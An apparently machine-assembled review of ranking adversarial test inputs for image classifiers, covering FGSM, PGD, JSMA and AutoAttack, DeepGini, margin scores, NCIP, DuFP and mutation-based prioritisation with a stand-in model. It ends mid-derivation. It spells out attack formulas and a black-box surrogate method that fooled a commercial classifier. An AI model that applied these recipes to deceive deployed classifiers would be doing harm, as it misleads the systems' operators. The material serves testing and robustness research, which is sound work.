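# Prioritising adversarial test inputs: effects on test diversity and on retraining

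## Adversarial inputs, limited budgets and what a test set is for

Test prioritisation is the ranking of candidate test inputs so that testers run, label or retrain on the most useful ones first. It began in conventional software engineering, and researchers have since applied it to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from code written line by line. For a neural network, a test is an input such as a photograph, and a failure is a wrong answer. The model under test is the network whose failures the tester is looking for, and the budget is the number of inputs the tester can select.

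Adversarial inputs strain that budget more than most inputs do, because an algorithm can produce thousands of them. They are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model may misclassify them while a person would not. An obvious way to rank them is by how easily each one makes the model fail. This tends to find many failures, but they may be the same failure many times over. How much that matters depends on what the tester will use the selected inputs for. Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 papers on test selection, 23 of which used image data.

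### What a classifier outputs and how attacks change it

An image classifier computes one score for each class it knows. The softmax function then turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_N$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities add up to 1, and the model labels the image with the most probable class. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, has ten classes, so the model outputs ten probabilities. For one clear image of a 7, the network studied in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) gave the class "7" a probability of 0.99.

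To make an adversarial input, an attacker starts from an image that the model labels correctly and searches within a fixed distance of it for an image that the model labels differently. Researchers usually measure this distance as the largest change to any single pixel, and call the limit ε. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, they commonly set ε to 0.3 for MNIST and to 8/255, about 0.03, for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

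The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in one step. Training already uses a loss $J$, a number that grows as the output moves away from the true label $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image $x$ shows, pixel by pixel, whether lightening or darkening would make the loss larger. FGSM moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction at once, with $\theta$ standing for the model's parameters:

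$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Changes this small can cause errors because their effects add up across pixels. If a unit of the network sums $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, the attack can shift that sum by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.25, one MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. A ranking that puts low-confidence outputs first would tend to place such errors near the bottom. Li (2024) notes more generally, in *Test Input Prioritization for Deep Neural Networks*, that an attack can leave a model more confident when it is wrong.

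FGSM is fast but imprecise. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that its designers did not intend it to find the smallest change that works. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small FGSM-style steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and brings the image back whenever it moves beyond ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and started each run from a random point near the original image.

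The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), described by Papernot and colleagues, changes a few pixels a lot, whereas FGSM and PGD change all of them a little. The attacker picks a target class, say "1" for an image of a 7, and computes how changing each pixel would affect each class probability. The algorithm then chooses the two pixels that together do most to raise the target class's probability and lower the others, alters them, and repeats until the model outputs the target class or the algorithm reaches its limit on altered pixels. Papernot and colleagues reached the target class in 97.1% of attempts, altering 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784.

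An attack can also fail, and an input that causes an error in one network may not cause one in another. A pool of adversarial inputs therefore usually contains some tests that the network passes and some that it fails, which gives testers a reason to rank them.

### What the budget pays for

With natural inputs, most of the effort goes into finding the right answer for each one. In *DeepGini*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) give the example of ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that more than 49,000 workers took about nine years to label. Li explains that labelling takes so much effort because several people usually have to label each input to keep the labels consistent, test sets are large, and some labels need an expert.

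Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStop*, express the trade-off as a rule. If a label costs $c$ and finding a misclassified input is worth $v$, labelling is worthwhile as long as the chance that the next input is misclassified exceeds $c/v$. If a label costs $1 and finding an error is worth $20, the tester should stop when that chance drops below 5%. They tried the rule on a CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 1,196 of 10,000 test images. They labelled the images in the order given by DeepGini, a score of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes, and stopped after 2,348 labels, having found 945 of the errors. A random sample of that size would have contained about 280.

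Adversarial inputs made from labelled images don't need to be labelled again. A 7 with a few altered pixels is still a 7, so the tester copies the label from the original. This works only if the changes are small. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, in which case the original label no longer applies.

The remaining costs are running the model and retraining it. Feng and colleagues call the running cost negligible beside manual labelling, which is reasonable for a small image classifier. It is less so for large language models, where Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, count running the model as a separate expense. Once the label is known, a single run of the model shows whether an adversarial input fails. A score such as DeepGini needs that same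 run, so it cannot save running time. It can only save on retraining and on the hours people spend working out why the failures happened.

### Misclassifications and faults

A misclassification is a single input that the model labels wrongly. A fault is an underlying cause of error, and one fault can produce many misclassifications. Suppose a digit classifier saw few sevens with a short top stroke during training and now reads forty of them as 1. A tester who finds all forty has found forty misclassifications but only one fault. A second tester finds ten of those sevens and ten open-topped fours that the model reads as 9. If the fours share a cause of their own, the second tester has found two faults with half as many misclassifications.

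In an ordinary program, a fault is a piece of code that an engineer can find and repair. A network has no such piece of code because its behaviour depends on computations spread across the whole network, as Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) observe in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*. Testers therefore have to infer faults from failures. Zhang and colleagues group misclassified inputs that lie close together in a space of image features and treat each group as one fault. A rougher proxy is the fault type, the pair of true label and wrong prediction, such as a 7 read as a 1. It needs no clustering, but it merges different causes that produce the same mistake.

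The literature uses the word "fault" loosely. In a footnote, Ma and colleagues equate misclassifications with faults. Shen and colleagues define a fault as any input on which the model is wrong, so the 79% of "faults" they recovered in the CIFAR-10 experiment are misclassified images. Many faults in this sense can come from very few causes.

### Three uses of a selected set

Testers select inputs for different purposes, and a selection that serves one can be poor for another. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) and Zhang and colleagues draw much the same lines, and the latter give formal definitions for a budget of fixed size:

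- To expose failures, choose the inputs on which the model's accuracy is lowest.
- To estimate accuracy, choose the inputs on which the model's accuracy comes closest to its accuracy on the whole pool.
- To supply training data, choose the inputs that, after retraining, give the highest accuracy on the part of the pool that was left over.

Selecting inputs to expose failures can conflict with estimating accuracy. In Shen and colleagues' study, the network made 945 errors on 2,348 selected images, an accuracy of about 60%, compared with 88% on the full 10,000. The selection was good at finding failures, but its raw accuracy was a poor estimate of the network's overall accuracy. Asgari and colleagues describe the two aims as complementary but often conflicting. In their tests on 17 models that classify computer code, measures of the model's uncertainty were good at finding failures early, while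 measures based on its internal representations gave steadier estimates of accuracy.

It is less clear which inputs to choose for retraining. The inputs a model gets wrong seem the most useful, but training on forty near-identical images of a seven may improve it little more than training on ten. Researchers have seldom tested a selection method for every purpose. Of the 15 methods that Zhang and colleagues compared, earlier work had tested nine for only one purpose and none for all three.

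### Retraining, adversarial training and robustness

Testers usually retrain a model on a selection only once. They take a fixed set of adversarial inputs, made against the model before retraining, and train it on them with their correct labels, either alone or mixed with the original training data. The retraining gain is the change in accuracy on held-out inputs. Zhang and colleagues measure it on the candidates that were not selected, so that they don't train and test the model on the same inputs.

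Adversarial training makes new adversarial inputs against the current model at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues gave half the weight in the loss to the original images and half to FGSM versions that they kept renewing, and the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues wrote the general problem as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

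The inner part is the attack, which finds the alteration $\delta$ in the permitted set $S$ that makes the loss $L$ largest. The outer part is training, which chooses the parameters $\theta$ that keep this worst loss small on average over the data. One-off retraining solves the inner problem once, for the old parameters, and then changes them. The new model may have adversarial inputs of its own that nobody has looked for. Renewing the inputs doesn't guarantee robustness either if the attack is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against FGSM with large alterations, the networks learned the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and were not robust to PGD.

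Two measures of accuracy distinguish these cases. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker makes new adversarial inputs against that model. An MNIST network with a clean accuracy of 99.2% had a robust accuracy of only 6.4% under the FGSM attack. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, about eight points lower than with ordinary training, and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under the PGD attack. Accuracy on old adversarial inputs held back from the pool is neither clean nor robust accuracy, because the attacker made those inputs against an earlier version of the model.

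Robust accuracy measured with a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. PGD can be weak in ways that are hard to spot. Its fixed step size may suit one model and not another, and the gradient of its usual loss shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for the true class approaches 1. When the model is very confident, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction in which to change the input.

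AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), closes these gaps by running four attacks and counting an image as lost if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not fade when the model is confident. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published deterministic models. In all but one case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defences, reports accuracy under AutoAttack, according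 to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

### Three views of a good selection

Feng and colleagues would first test the inputs most likely to fail, so that if the money runs out early, the tester has already seen as many failures as possible. Others make diversity an explicit goal. DeepGD, for example, selects inputs based on both the model's uncertainty and how much the inputs differ from one another. A stricter approach is to judge a selection only by the retrained model. Kim and colleagues, quoted by Ma and colleagues, hold that a useful test criterion must ultimately lead to a more accurate system.

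## The case for testing the likeliest failures first

A test of an image classifier succeeds when the model gives an image the wrong label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* that, because this goal is so precise, testers should rank inputs by how close each one comes to causing an error. They see choosing a varied set of inputs as a habit that researchers brought over from testing conventional software.

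Varied inputs make sense for conventional software because testers usually can't tell how near a test is to a bug. A large program contains pointers, data structures and indirect function calls, any of which may hide a bug, and varied inputs run more of the code. Testers looking for one particular kind of bug can do better. To find errors that occur when two parts of a program run at the same time, for example, they should favour inputs that bring the program close to code that can run concurrently. Wang and colleagues call this directed testing and argue that testing a neural network is also directed testing. A network consists of a few simple numerical operations, and its output scores show how close it is to a wrong answer.

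Testers who rank inputs by likelihood of failure also don't have to infer faults from failures, because anyone with the correct label can recognise a misclassification.

### DeepGini

The best-known score of this kind is DeepGini, which needs only the model's output probabilities. Imagine a bag of coloured balls, with one colour for each class, mixed in the proportions $p_1, \dots, p_N$ that the model gives for an image. Draw a ball, put it back and draw again. Both balls have colour $i$ with probability $p_i^2$, so the chance that the two colours differ is

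$$\xi = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^2$$

Feng and colleagues use this number as the score. If a model with three classes outputs (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for one image, the score is 1 − (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.64) = 0.34. If it outputs (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for another, the score is 1 − (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.64, so the tester looks at the second image first. The score is highest when all classes are equally probable, reaching 0.9 for a model with ten classes. Entropy, a more familiar measure of how spread out probabilities are, behaves almost the same way. Feng and colleagues chose the sum of squares mainly because it is simpler to compute.

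To measure how early a ranking finds the failures, they used the average percentage of fault detection (APFD), a standard measure from conventional software testing. If $k$ of $n$ inputs fail and the $i$-th failure is at position $o_i$ in the ranking, then

$$\mathrm{APFD} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} o_i}{kn} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

With ten inputs and failures at positions 1, 2 and 4, the APFD is 0.82. Even a perfect ranking, with the failures at positions 1, 2 and 3, would score only 0.85. Feng and colleagues therefore rescaled the measure so that the best ranking scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

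For a small MNIST network, DeepGini scored 0.984 on the 10,000 original test images and 0.991 with 39,705 adversarial inputs added. Rankings by neuron coverage (the share of a network's neurons, or of their output ranges, that a test set activates) and by related criteria scored at most 0.658 and 0.503 respectively, and some did worse than a random order. For several coverage criteria, a few dozen images or fewer activated everything that the whole test set could, which left no basis for ordering the rest.

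Feng and colleagues also retrained their models. They split the adversarial inputs, all of which the original models had misclassified, into two halves. They ranked one half, added its top 10% to the training data and measured accuracy on the other half. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, average accuracy rose to 96% with DeepGini and to 83–85% with the coverage rankings. These results helped to establish the method, but they measure accuracy on adversarial inputs generated before retraining, not robust accuracy. The averages also lack a random-selection baseline, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the ranking.

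DeepGini's weakness is that it gives low priority to the confident errors that attacks can cause. It assumes that a model tends to err when its probabilities are similar, which Feng and colleagues admit is not always true. Byun, Sharma and colleagues tested similar rankings based on confidence, uncertainty and surprise in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019). They describe an altered image that looks like an ostrich to a person but that a model labels a panda with 99% confidence. Its DeepGini score would be about 0.02.

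### Margin and loss scores

A tester who already has the correct label, as is usual with adversarial inputs, can find confident errors too. Wang and colleagues define two scores that use the label. The margin score compares the output score $z_y$ of the correct class with the highest score of any other class:

$$M(x') = \max_{j \neq y} \big( z_j(x') - z_y(x') \big)$$

Suppose a model gives an image of a 7 a score of 5.0 for "7" and 3.5 for "1", its closest rival. The margin score is −1.5. If an alteration changes the two scores to 4.1 and 4.3, the margin score becomes +0.2 and the model classifies the image as a 1. Ties aside, the margin score is positive exactly when the model is wrong.

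The loss score is the training loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. It is about 0.01 when $p_y$ is 0.99 and about 0.92 when $p_y$ is 0.4. The two scores rank altered images in nearly the same order.

Both require the tester to run the model on every candidate. To save that cost, Wang and colleagues estimate the scores from the gradient at the original image. If $g$ is the score and $\Delta$ the alteration, then for small alterations

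$$g(x + \Delta) \approx g(x) + \Delta^{\top} \nabla g(x)$$

The tester runs the model once, computes the gradient once, and then needs only a quick multiplication for each candidate. The tester can also use the approximation to construct an alteration instead of choosing one. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the alteration that raises the estimate most is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla g)$. With the loss as the score, this is FGSM, and repeating the step gives PGD. On this account, researchers who attack networks are doing directed testing.

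The approximation works only close to the original image. Rotating an image by a few degrees keeps its meaning but changes many pixels a lot, so the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the result. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using gradient scores for small distortions and running the model for larger changes such as rotation, zoom or blur, which they call natural transformations.

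### Why diversity scores miss small distortions

Wang and colleagues compared these scores with several from the diversity literature. Two measure how much an alteration changes the model's internal activations or its output scores, on the theory that an input processed very differently from the original may also receive a different label. The others are neuron coverage and adaptive test selection (ATS), which favours uncertain inputs with varied patterns of output.

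They first checked how closely each ranking agreed with a ranking by loss. On their measure of agreement, identical lists of 28 items score 1 and random lists score about 0.52. For small distortions, the ranking by movement of internal activations scored between 0.54 and 0.57 across eight networks, barely better than random. For natural transformations, it scored between 0.71 and 0.77. Ranking by neuron coverage gave much the same pattern.

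The likely reason is that a score based on distance records how far the activations move but not in which direction. Two small distortions of the same size may move the activations about equally far, one towards a wrong class and the other away from it, and so get similar scores. Natural transformations vary much more in their effect, and a large movement often carries an image across the boundary between classes. On CIFAR-10, the natural transformations changed pixel values about a hundred times as much overall as the small distortions did.

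The main experiment used four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). In each of five rounds, Wang and colleagues made altered versions of each test image, kept the version that a given score ranked highest, and started the next round from it. Each small distortion was a fifth of the usual ε, so five rounds added up to the full limit. The table shows the results for a CIFAR-10 network with an initial accuracy of 92.3%. Lower figures mean the score led to more failures.

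| Score used to choose the altered image | Small distortions | Natural transformations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, from running the model | 87.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Loss, from running the model | 87.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Margin, from the gradient | 9.5% | 27.9% | 10.9% |
| Loss, from the gradient | 6.1% | 35.4% | 3.4% |
| Movement of internal activations | 92.1% | 11.5% | 12.4% |
| Movement of output scores | 91.9% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
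| ATS | 91.2% | 18.0% | 17.8% |
| Neuron coverage | 92.2% | 23.5% | 30.9% |

With small distortions, the gradient scores cut accuracy to below 10%, while the diversity scores hardly changed it. With natural transformations, the gradient scores did worse than every diversity score, as the limits of the approximation would suggest. When both kinds of change were available, a margin score that used the gradient for small changes and ran the model for large ones cut accuracy to zero. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the model's predictions for the unaltered images in place of the correct labels, and the scores ranked in much the same order.

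The comparison under small distortions is uneven, because the gradient scores were used to construct distortions, whereas the other scores were used to choose from 140 random ones. Among those other scores, the margin score lowered accuracy by about five percentage points and the diversity scores by at most about one. The direct scores still did better, but most of the difference comes from being able to build an attack. A tester with a fixed pool of adversarial inputs has already built the attacks.

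The margin score also has a built-in advantage when the tester runs the model on every candidate, because it is positive only for errors, so the highest-scoring candidate is a failure whenever any candidate fails. In the first round of natural transformations, the model still labelled 10.8% of images correctly when the transformations were chosen by margin score, so about nine images in ten had at least one transformation that caused an error. Choosing by neuron coverage gave a failing version for only about 60% of the images. The experiment therefore shows how many available failures are missed when testers choose by a diversity score, but a tester who has run every candidate and has the labels can find the failures without a score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, with unlimited computing power, one could run everything.

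The experiment also could not show whether direct scores produce repetitive selections. It used each score to pick one altered version of every test image, so the chosen inputs always covered the whole test set. A tester who ranks a single large pool and keeps the top 5% could end up with inputs from only part of the test set.

### Two prioritisation methods from 2026

Researchers have recently looked for better signs of failure than the model's final probabilities. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks inputs by how much the model's predictions changed during training. Its method, NCIP, compares predictions across checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The probabilities tend to shift more between checkpoints for difficult images than for easy ones. Some other methods slightly disturb the finished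 model and rank inputs by how much its predictions change, but NCIP uses the changes that training has already produced.

The name comes from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. Images of the same class come to produce nearly identical features, and the weight vectors for the different classes spread out at almost equal angles. Liu and colleagues measure how equal those angles are at each checkpoint and select 30 checkpoints that cover a wide range of values, always including the final model. If $S$ is the set of selected checkpoints, $p_c^{(m)}$ the probability of class $c$ at checkpoint $m$, and $T$ the final checkpoint, the instability of an input is

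$$\mathrm{TVD}(x) = \frac{1}{2|S|} \sum_{m \in S} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \big| p_c^{(m)}(x) - p_c^{(T)}(x) \big|$$

The method combines this with a second measure, which is high when the final model gives its two most probable classes similar probabilities. It needs no labels or training data, but it does need the checkpoints, which an outside tester may not have.

For the adversarial test, Liu and colleagues attacked six networks with FGSM, PGD and two other methods and pooled the results. They scored each ranking against a perfect one, which scores 1. Over the whole pool, NCIP averaged 0.937 and DeepGini 0.895. Over the first 500 inputs, which matter most to a tester with a small budget, NCIP averaged 0.962 and DeepGini 0.964. Liu and colleagues describe NCIP as second-best on both measures, but in their results five methods beat it on the first 500. Most of the pool consisted of failures, so a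 random order already scored 0.795 on the first 500, which left little room for ranking to help. TDPR had the best average on both measures. It is an older method that trains a separate model to recognise failures from how predictions changed during training.

Liu and colleagues report on diversity, but only for unaltered images. On one CIFAR-100 network, with a budget of 5% of the test images, NCIP found 374 fault types and DeepGini found 360. Instability alone found 260, so NCIP's gain depended on the choice of checkpoints and on the second measure. A ranking that finds more failures usually finds more fault types too, so it is hard to attribute the small difference between NCIP and DeepGini to more varied selection.

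They also fine-tuned models on the top 20% of inputs and report improvements of 1.52% to 5.94%. They describe this range in one place as NCIP's gain in accuracy and in another as its advantage over other methods. Either way, the figures measure accuracy on a held-out test set, not robust accuracy.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, take a different approach with a method called DuFP. They compare the features of each input with those of the training images, using the last layer before the output. An input is ambiguous if its features lie about as close to another class as to the predicted one. It is atypical if few training images of the predicted class lie nearby. An image can be atypical without being ambiguous: it may be far from every class but still closest to one, and the model may then label it with great confidence. DuFP rescales both measures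 to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

$$s = (1 - \lambda)\, s_{\text{ambiguity}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{atypicality}}$$

Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2 for most datasets, so ambiguity counts for more. Atypicality is measured against the training data, not against the other selected inputs, so it doesn't measure how diverse the selection is. Two nearly identical atypical images would both rank near the top.

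Their adversarial pools were half unaltered and half attacked images. On these pools, DeepGini did about as well as a random order for three of the four image datasets. Its APFD, without rescaling and multiplied by 100, was 51.6 on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), 49.6 on CIFAR-10 and 50.3 on SVHN, while a random order scores about 50. DuFP scored 66.8, 55.6 and 65.8 on the same datasets. A perfect ranking scores about 75 if half the inputs in a pool fail, so DuFP still has considerable room to improve, particularly on CIFAR-10.

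On the fourth dataset, 100 classes from ImageNet, DeepGini scored 84.3 and DuFP 85.1. Scores that high are possible only if less than about a third of the pool failed, which means many of the attacks on that network did not work.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 0.991 that Feng and colleagues reported for a pool of original and adversarial images. Both studies used FGSM and two of the same stronger attacks, so the choice of attacks does not fully explain the gap. The studies also used different networks and different mixtures of images, with adversarial images making up about four-fifths of the earlier pool. At the least, DeepGini's early success does not extend to every set of adversarial inputs.

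Li and colleagues also found a result that counts against the claim that diversity scores are useless against small distortions. On the adversarial SVHN pool, simply ranking inputs by how many neurons they activate scored 69.4, the best of all their methods. They suggest that the attacks may happen to activate neurons that are usually inactive. The same ranking scored below chance on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so it does not reliably predict failure, but the SVHN result shows that internal activity can sometimes reveal an attack when the output probabilities do not. Li and colleagues do not report fault types or retraining results.

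### When every misclassification counts the same

All these comparisons give a method equal credit for every misclassified input it finds. The view itself depends on the same assumption. If each misclassification is worth $v$ to the tester, the expected value of a selection $S$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value}] = v \sum_{i \in S} P(\text{input } i \text{ fails})$$

If the probabilities are accurate and all failures have equal value, a tester with a fixed budget maximises this sum by choosing the inputs most likely to fail. This holds even if the failures have a common cause, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. Replacing a likely failure with a less likely one for the sake of variety therefore lowers the sum.

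Valuing every failure equally is reasonable for some tasks. If a hospital wants to correct a model's wrong labels on a batch of scans before doctors use them, each error may affect a different patient, so finding forty similar errors is worth forty times as much as finding one. The assumption is weaker when the tester wants to understand or repair the model, because the value of another 7 that the model misreads as a 1 depends on which other inputs are selected. The formula does not account for this, which is the basis of the objection about repeated faults.

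Wang and colleagues accept that diversity can be useful for some purposes, such as checking fairness. If all the tests come from one group of people, a tester may never notice that the model performs worse for another. They also accept that diverse tests may suit systems that combine a network with ordinary software. They add that their scores might help to train more robust models, but they did not set out to test that.

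## Learning-based testing: ranking adversarial inputs by sensitivity

DeepGini and the margin score need a model's output probabilities or scores, but a tester of a classifier bought from another company may see only its labels. Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, propose a ranking for this situation. They train a small stand-in model to copy the model under test, make many slightly altered versions of the stand-in, and rank adversarial inputs by how often those versions change the label.

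The method ranks inputs by sensitivity, which is how readily the output changes when the model or the input is altered slightly. Rahman and Eisty expect the model under test to misclassify sensitive inputs more often. Because they measure sensitivity on the stand-in, a tester can rank an input before running the model under test on it. The method could therefore save computation, which DeepGini cannot do.

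### Sensitivity as a sign of an attack

The idea of altering the model comes from mutation testing. In conventional software, a tester makes small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and checks whether the existing tests detect them. Each changed program is called a mutant. *DeepMutation* (2018) applied the technique to neural networks, using mutants that differ from the trained network in a few weights or neurons. It gave each test set as a whole a mutation score, which was high if the set caused errors in many classes across many mutants.

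Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, scored single images instead. If $F$ is a set of mutants of a network $f$, the mutation score of an image $x$ is the share of mutants that disagree with the original:

$$\varsigma(x) = \frac{|\{f_i \in F : f_i(x) \neq f(x)\}|}{|F|}$$

They kept only mutants with at least 90% of the original network's accuracy, because a badly damaged network would also label ordinary images differently. They made 500 mutants of an MNIST network and 500 of a CIFAR-10 network by inverting the activation of a few neurons. The table gives the average mutation scores at the lowest mutation rate they tried for each network.

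| Images | MNIST (1% of neurons altered) | CIFAR-10 (0.3% altered) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, labelled correctly | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Unaltered, labelled wrongly | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| FGSM | 47.6% | 14.1% |
| JSMA | 50.8% | 28.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 12.1% | 19.8% |

Adversarial images are probably more sensitive to mutation because an attack is designed to change the label with as small an alteration as possible, so the altered image tends to end up just past the boundary between two classes. A mutation moves that boundary a little, which changes the labels of images close to it. Most ordinary images lie further away and keep their labels.

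Wang, Dong and colleagues used the mutation score to detect attacks on a model in use. With mutants made by inverting neurons, they detected 96.4% of adversarial MNIST images, using an average of 74 mutants per image, and 90.6% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images. They also raised false alarms on about 10% of normal MNIST images and 26% of normal CIFAR-10 images. An earlier paper, *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (2018), perturbed the image instead of the model. *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness* (2019) later used the score to flag wrong predictions of any kind on 100 ImageNet classes.

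These results only partly support Rahman and Eisty's idea, because detecting an attack is a different problem from ranking attacked images. Wang, Dong and colleagues count an image as adversarial only if the model mislabels it, so they had to separate successful attacks from ordinary images that the model labels correctly. A tester with a pool of attacked images has to separate successful attacks from failed ones. A failed attack may have moved an image most of the way to the decision boundary, making it sensitive too, even though the model still labels it correctly.

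### Training the stand-in

Learning-based testing is older than modern neural networks. It learns a model of a system from the system's outputs, uses that model to choose new tests, and improves the model whenever an output contradicts it. Earlier versions often translated the learned model into logical formulas and used a constraint solver to search for inputs that violate a required property. This takes a lot of computation when the learned model is complex. Rahman and Eisty use mutants of the learned model to rank existing inputs, without a solver.

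Their stand-in is LeNet-5, a small image classifier. They train it in a loop:

1. Run the model under test on a starting set of images and a separate validation set, and record its labels.
2. Train the stand-in on the starting set with those labels.
3. Compare the two models' labels on the validation set. Stop if the share that match exceeds a chosen threshold, or if it has not improved for a chosen number of rounds.
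4. Otherwise, make an altered copy of each training image and run both models on the copies. Add the copies on which the two models disagree to the training set, with the labels from the model under test, and return to step 2.

The loop needs no correct labels, because the stand-in only has to reproduce the answers of the model under test, including its mistakes.

The alteration in step 4 is Jacobian-based augmentation, which comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). If the model under test gives image $x$ the label $O(x)$, and $J_F(x)[O(x)]$ is the gradient of the stand-in's output for that label, the new image is

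$$x' = x + \lambda \, \mathrm{sign}\big(J_F(x)[O(x)]\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. This is an FGSM step in reverse. FGSM lowers the probability of the correct label, whereas this step raises the stand-in's probability for the label that the model under test gave. If the model under test labels the new image differently, the stand-in has probably learned the wrong features for that class, and the image is a useful correction.

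The original method kept every altered copy, so the training set doubled in each round. In one test, an attacker started with 150 MNIST images and could see only the labels from a commercial classifier. After six rounds, the attacker's stand-in model labelled 81.2% of test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the commercial model. Even so, 84.2% of the FGSM images made against the stand-in also fooled the commercial model. Starting from 100 hand-drawn digits, the stand-in reached only 67.0% accuracy, but 78.7% of the attacks made against it fooled the commercial model.

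A rough copy can therefore share many of the original's weaknesses, which is encouraging for Rahman and Eisty. But their ranking also needs the copy to show which attacked images fool the original and which do not, so its decision boundaries must lie in nearly the same places as the original's. They do not report how closely their copies matched the models under test.

### Mutating the stand-in

Rahman and Eisty alter the trained stand-in in three ways, all taken from *DeepMutation*:

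- Gaussian fuzzing replaces selected weights with random values, usually close to the old ones.
- Neuron activation inverse flips the sign of a neuron's output before the activation function, so that a neuron that would have been active is usually inactive, and vice versa.
- Neuron switch swaps two neurons in the same layer, so that each takes over the other's influence on the next layer.

Implementations differ even when the names are the same. In *DeepMutation*, Gaussian fuzzing draws the new weight from a normal distribution centred on the old weight. Wang, Dong and colleagues centre the distribution on the layer's average weight, which discards the old value and can change the network much more.

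The mutation rate, the share of weights or neurons altered, also has to suit the network. If it is too low, the mutants behave exactly like the stand-in and every input scores zero. If it is too high, even ordinary images change label. *DeepMutation* altered 1%, which was still the default in its software when *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (2026) used it. In the 236-neuron MNIST network that Wang, Dong and colleagues studied, 1% means three neurons.

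Rahman and Eisty found that inverting neurons at a low rate changed none of the stand-in's labels on the adversarial inputs. They chose their rates to separate inputs likely to fail from inputs likely to pass, but do not report them. They also tried a fourth alteration, shuffling the weights on a neuron's incoming connections, but dropped it because the mutants gave the same outputs as the stand-in. Wang, Dong and colleagues had detected 91.4% of adversarial MNIST images with the same kind of shuffling on a similar small network. The difference suggests that the method depends heavily on implementation and tuning.

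### Deciding when to stop

Running every input on every mutant would waste computation. If the first 30 mutants all give the same output as the stand-in for an image, the next 70 are unlikely to make the image look sensitive. Rahman and Eisty follow Wang, Dong and colleagues in using the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical procedure that checks the evidence after each observation and stops once the evidence is strong enough.

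The test compares two possibilities. Either the input's true mutation score is above a threshold $\varsigma_h$, or it is not. A margin $\delta$ on each side of the threshold gives two reference values, $p_0 = \varsigma_h + \delta$ for a sensitive input and $p_1 = \varsigma_h - \delta$ for an insensitive one. If $z$ of the first $n$ mutants have changed the label, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

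$$pr = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{z} \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-z}$$

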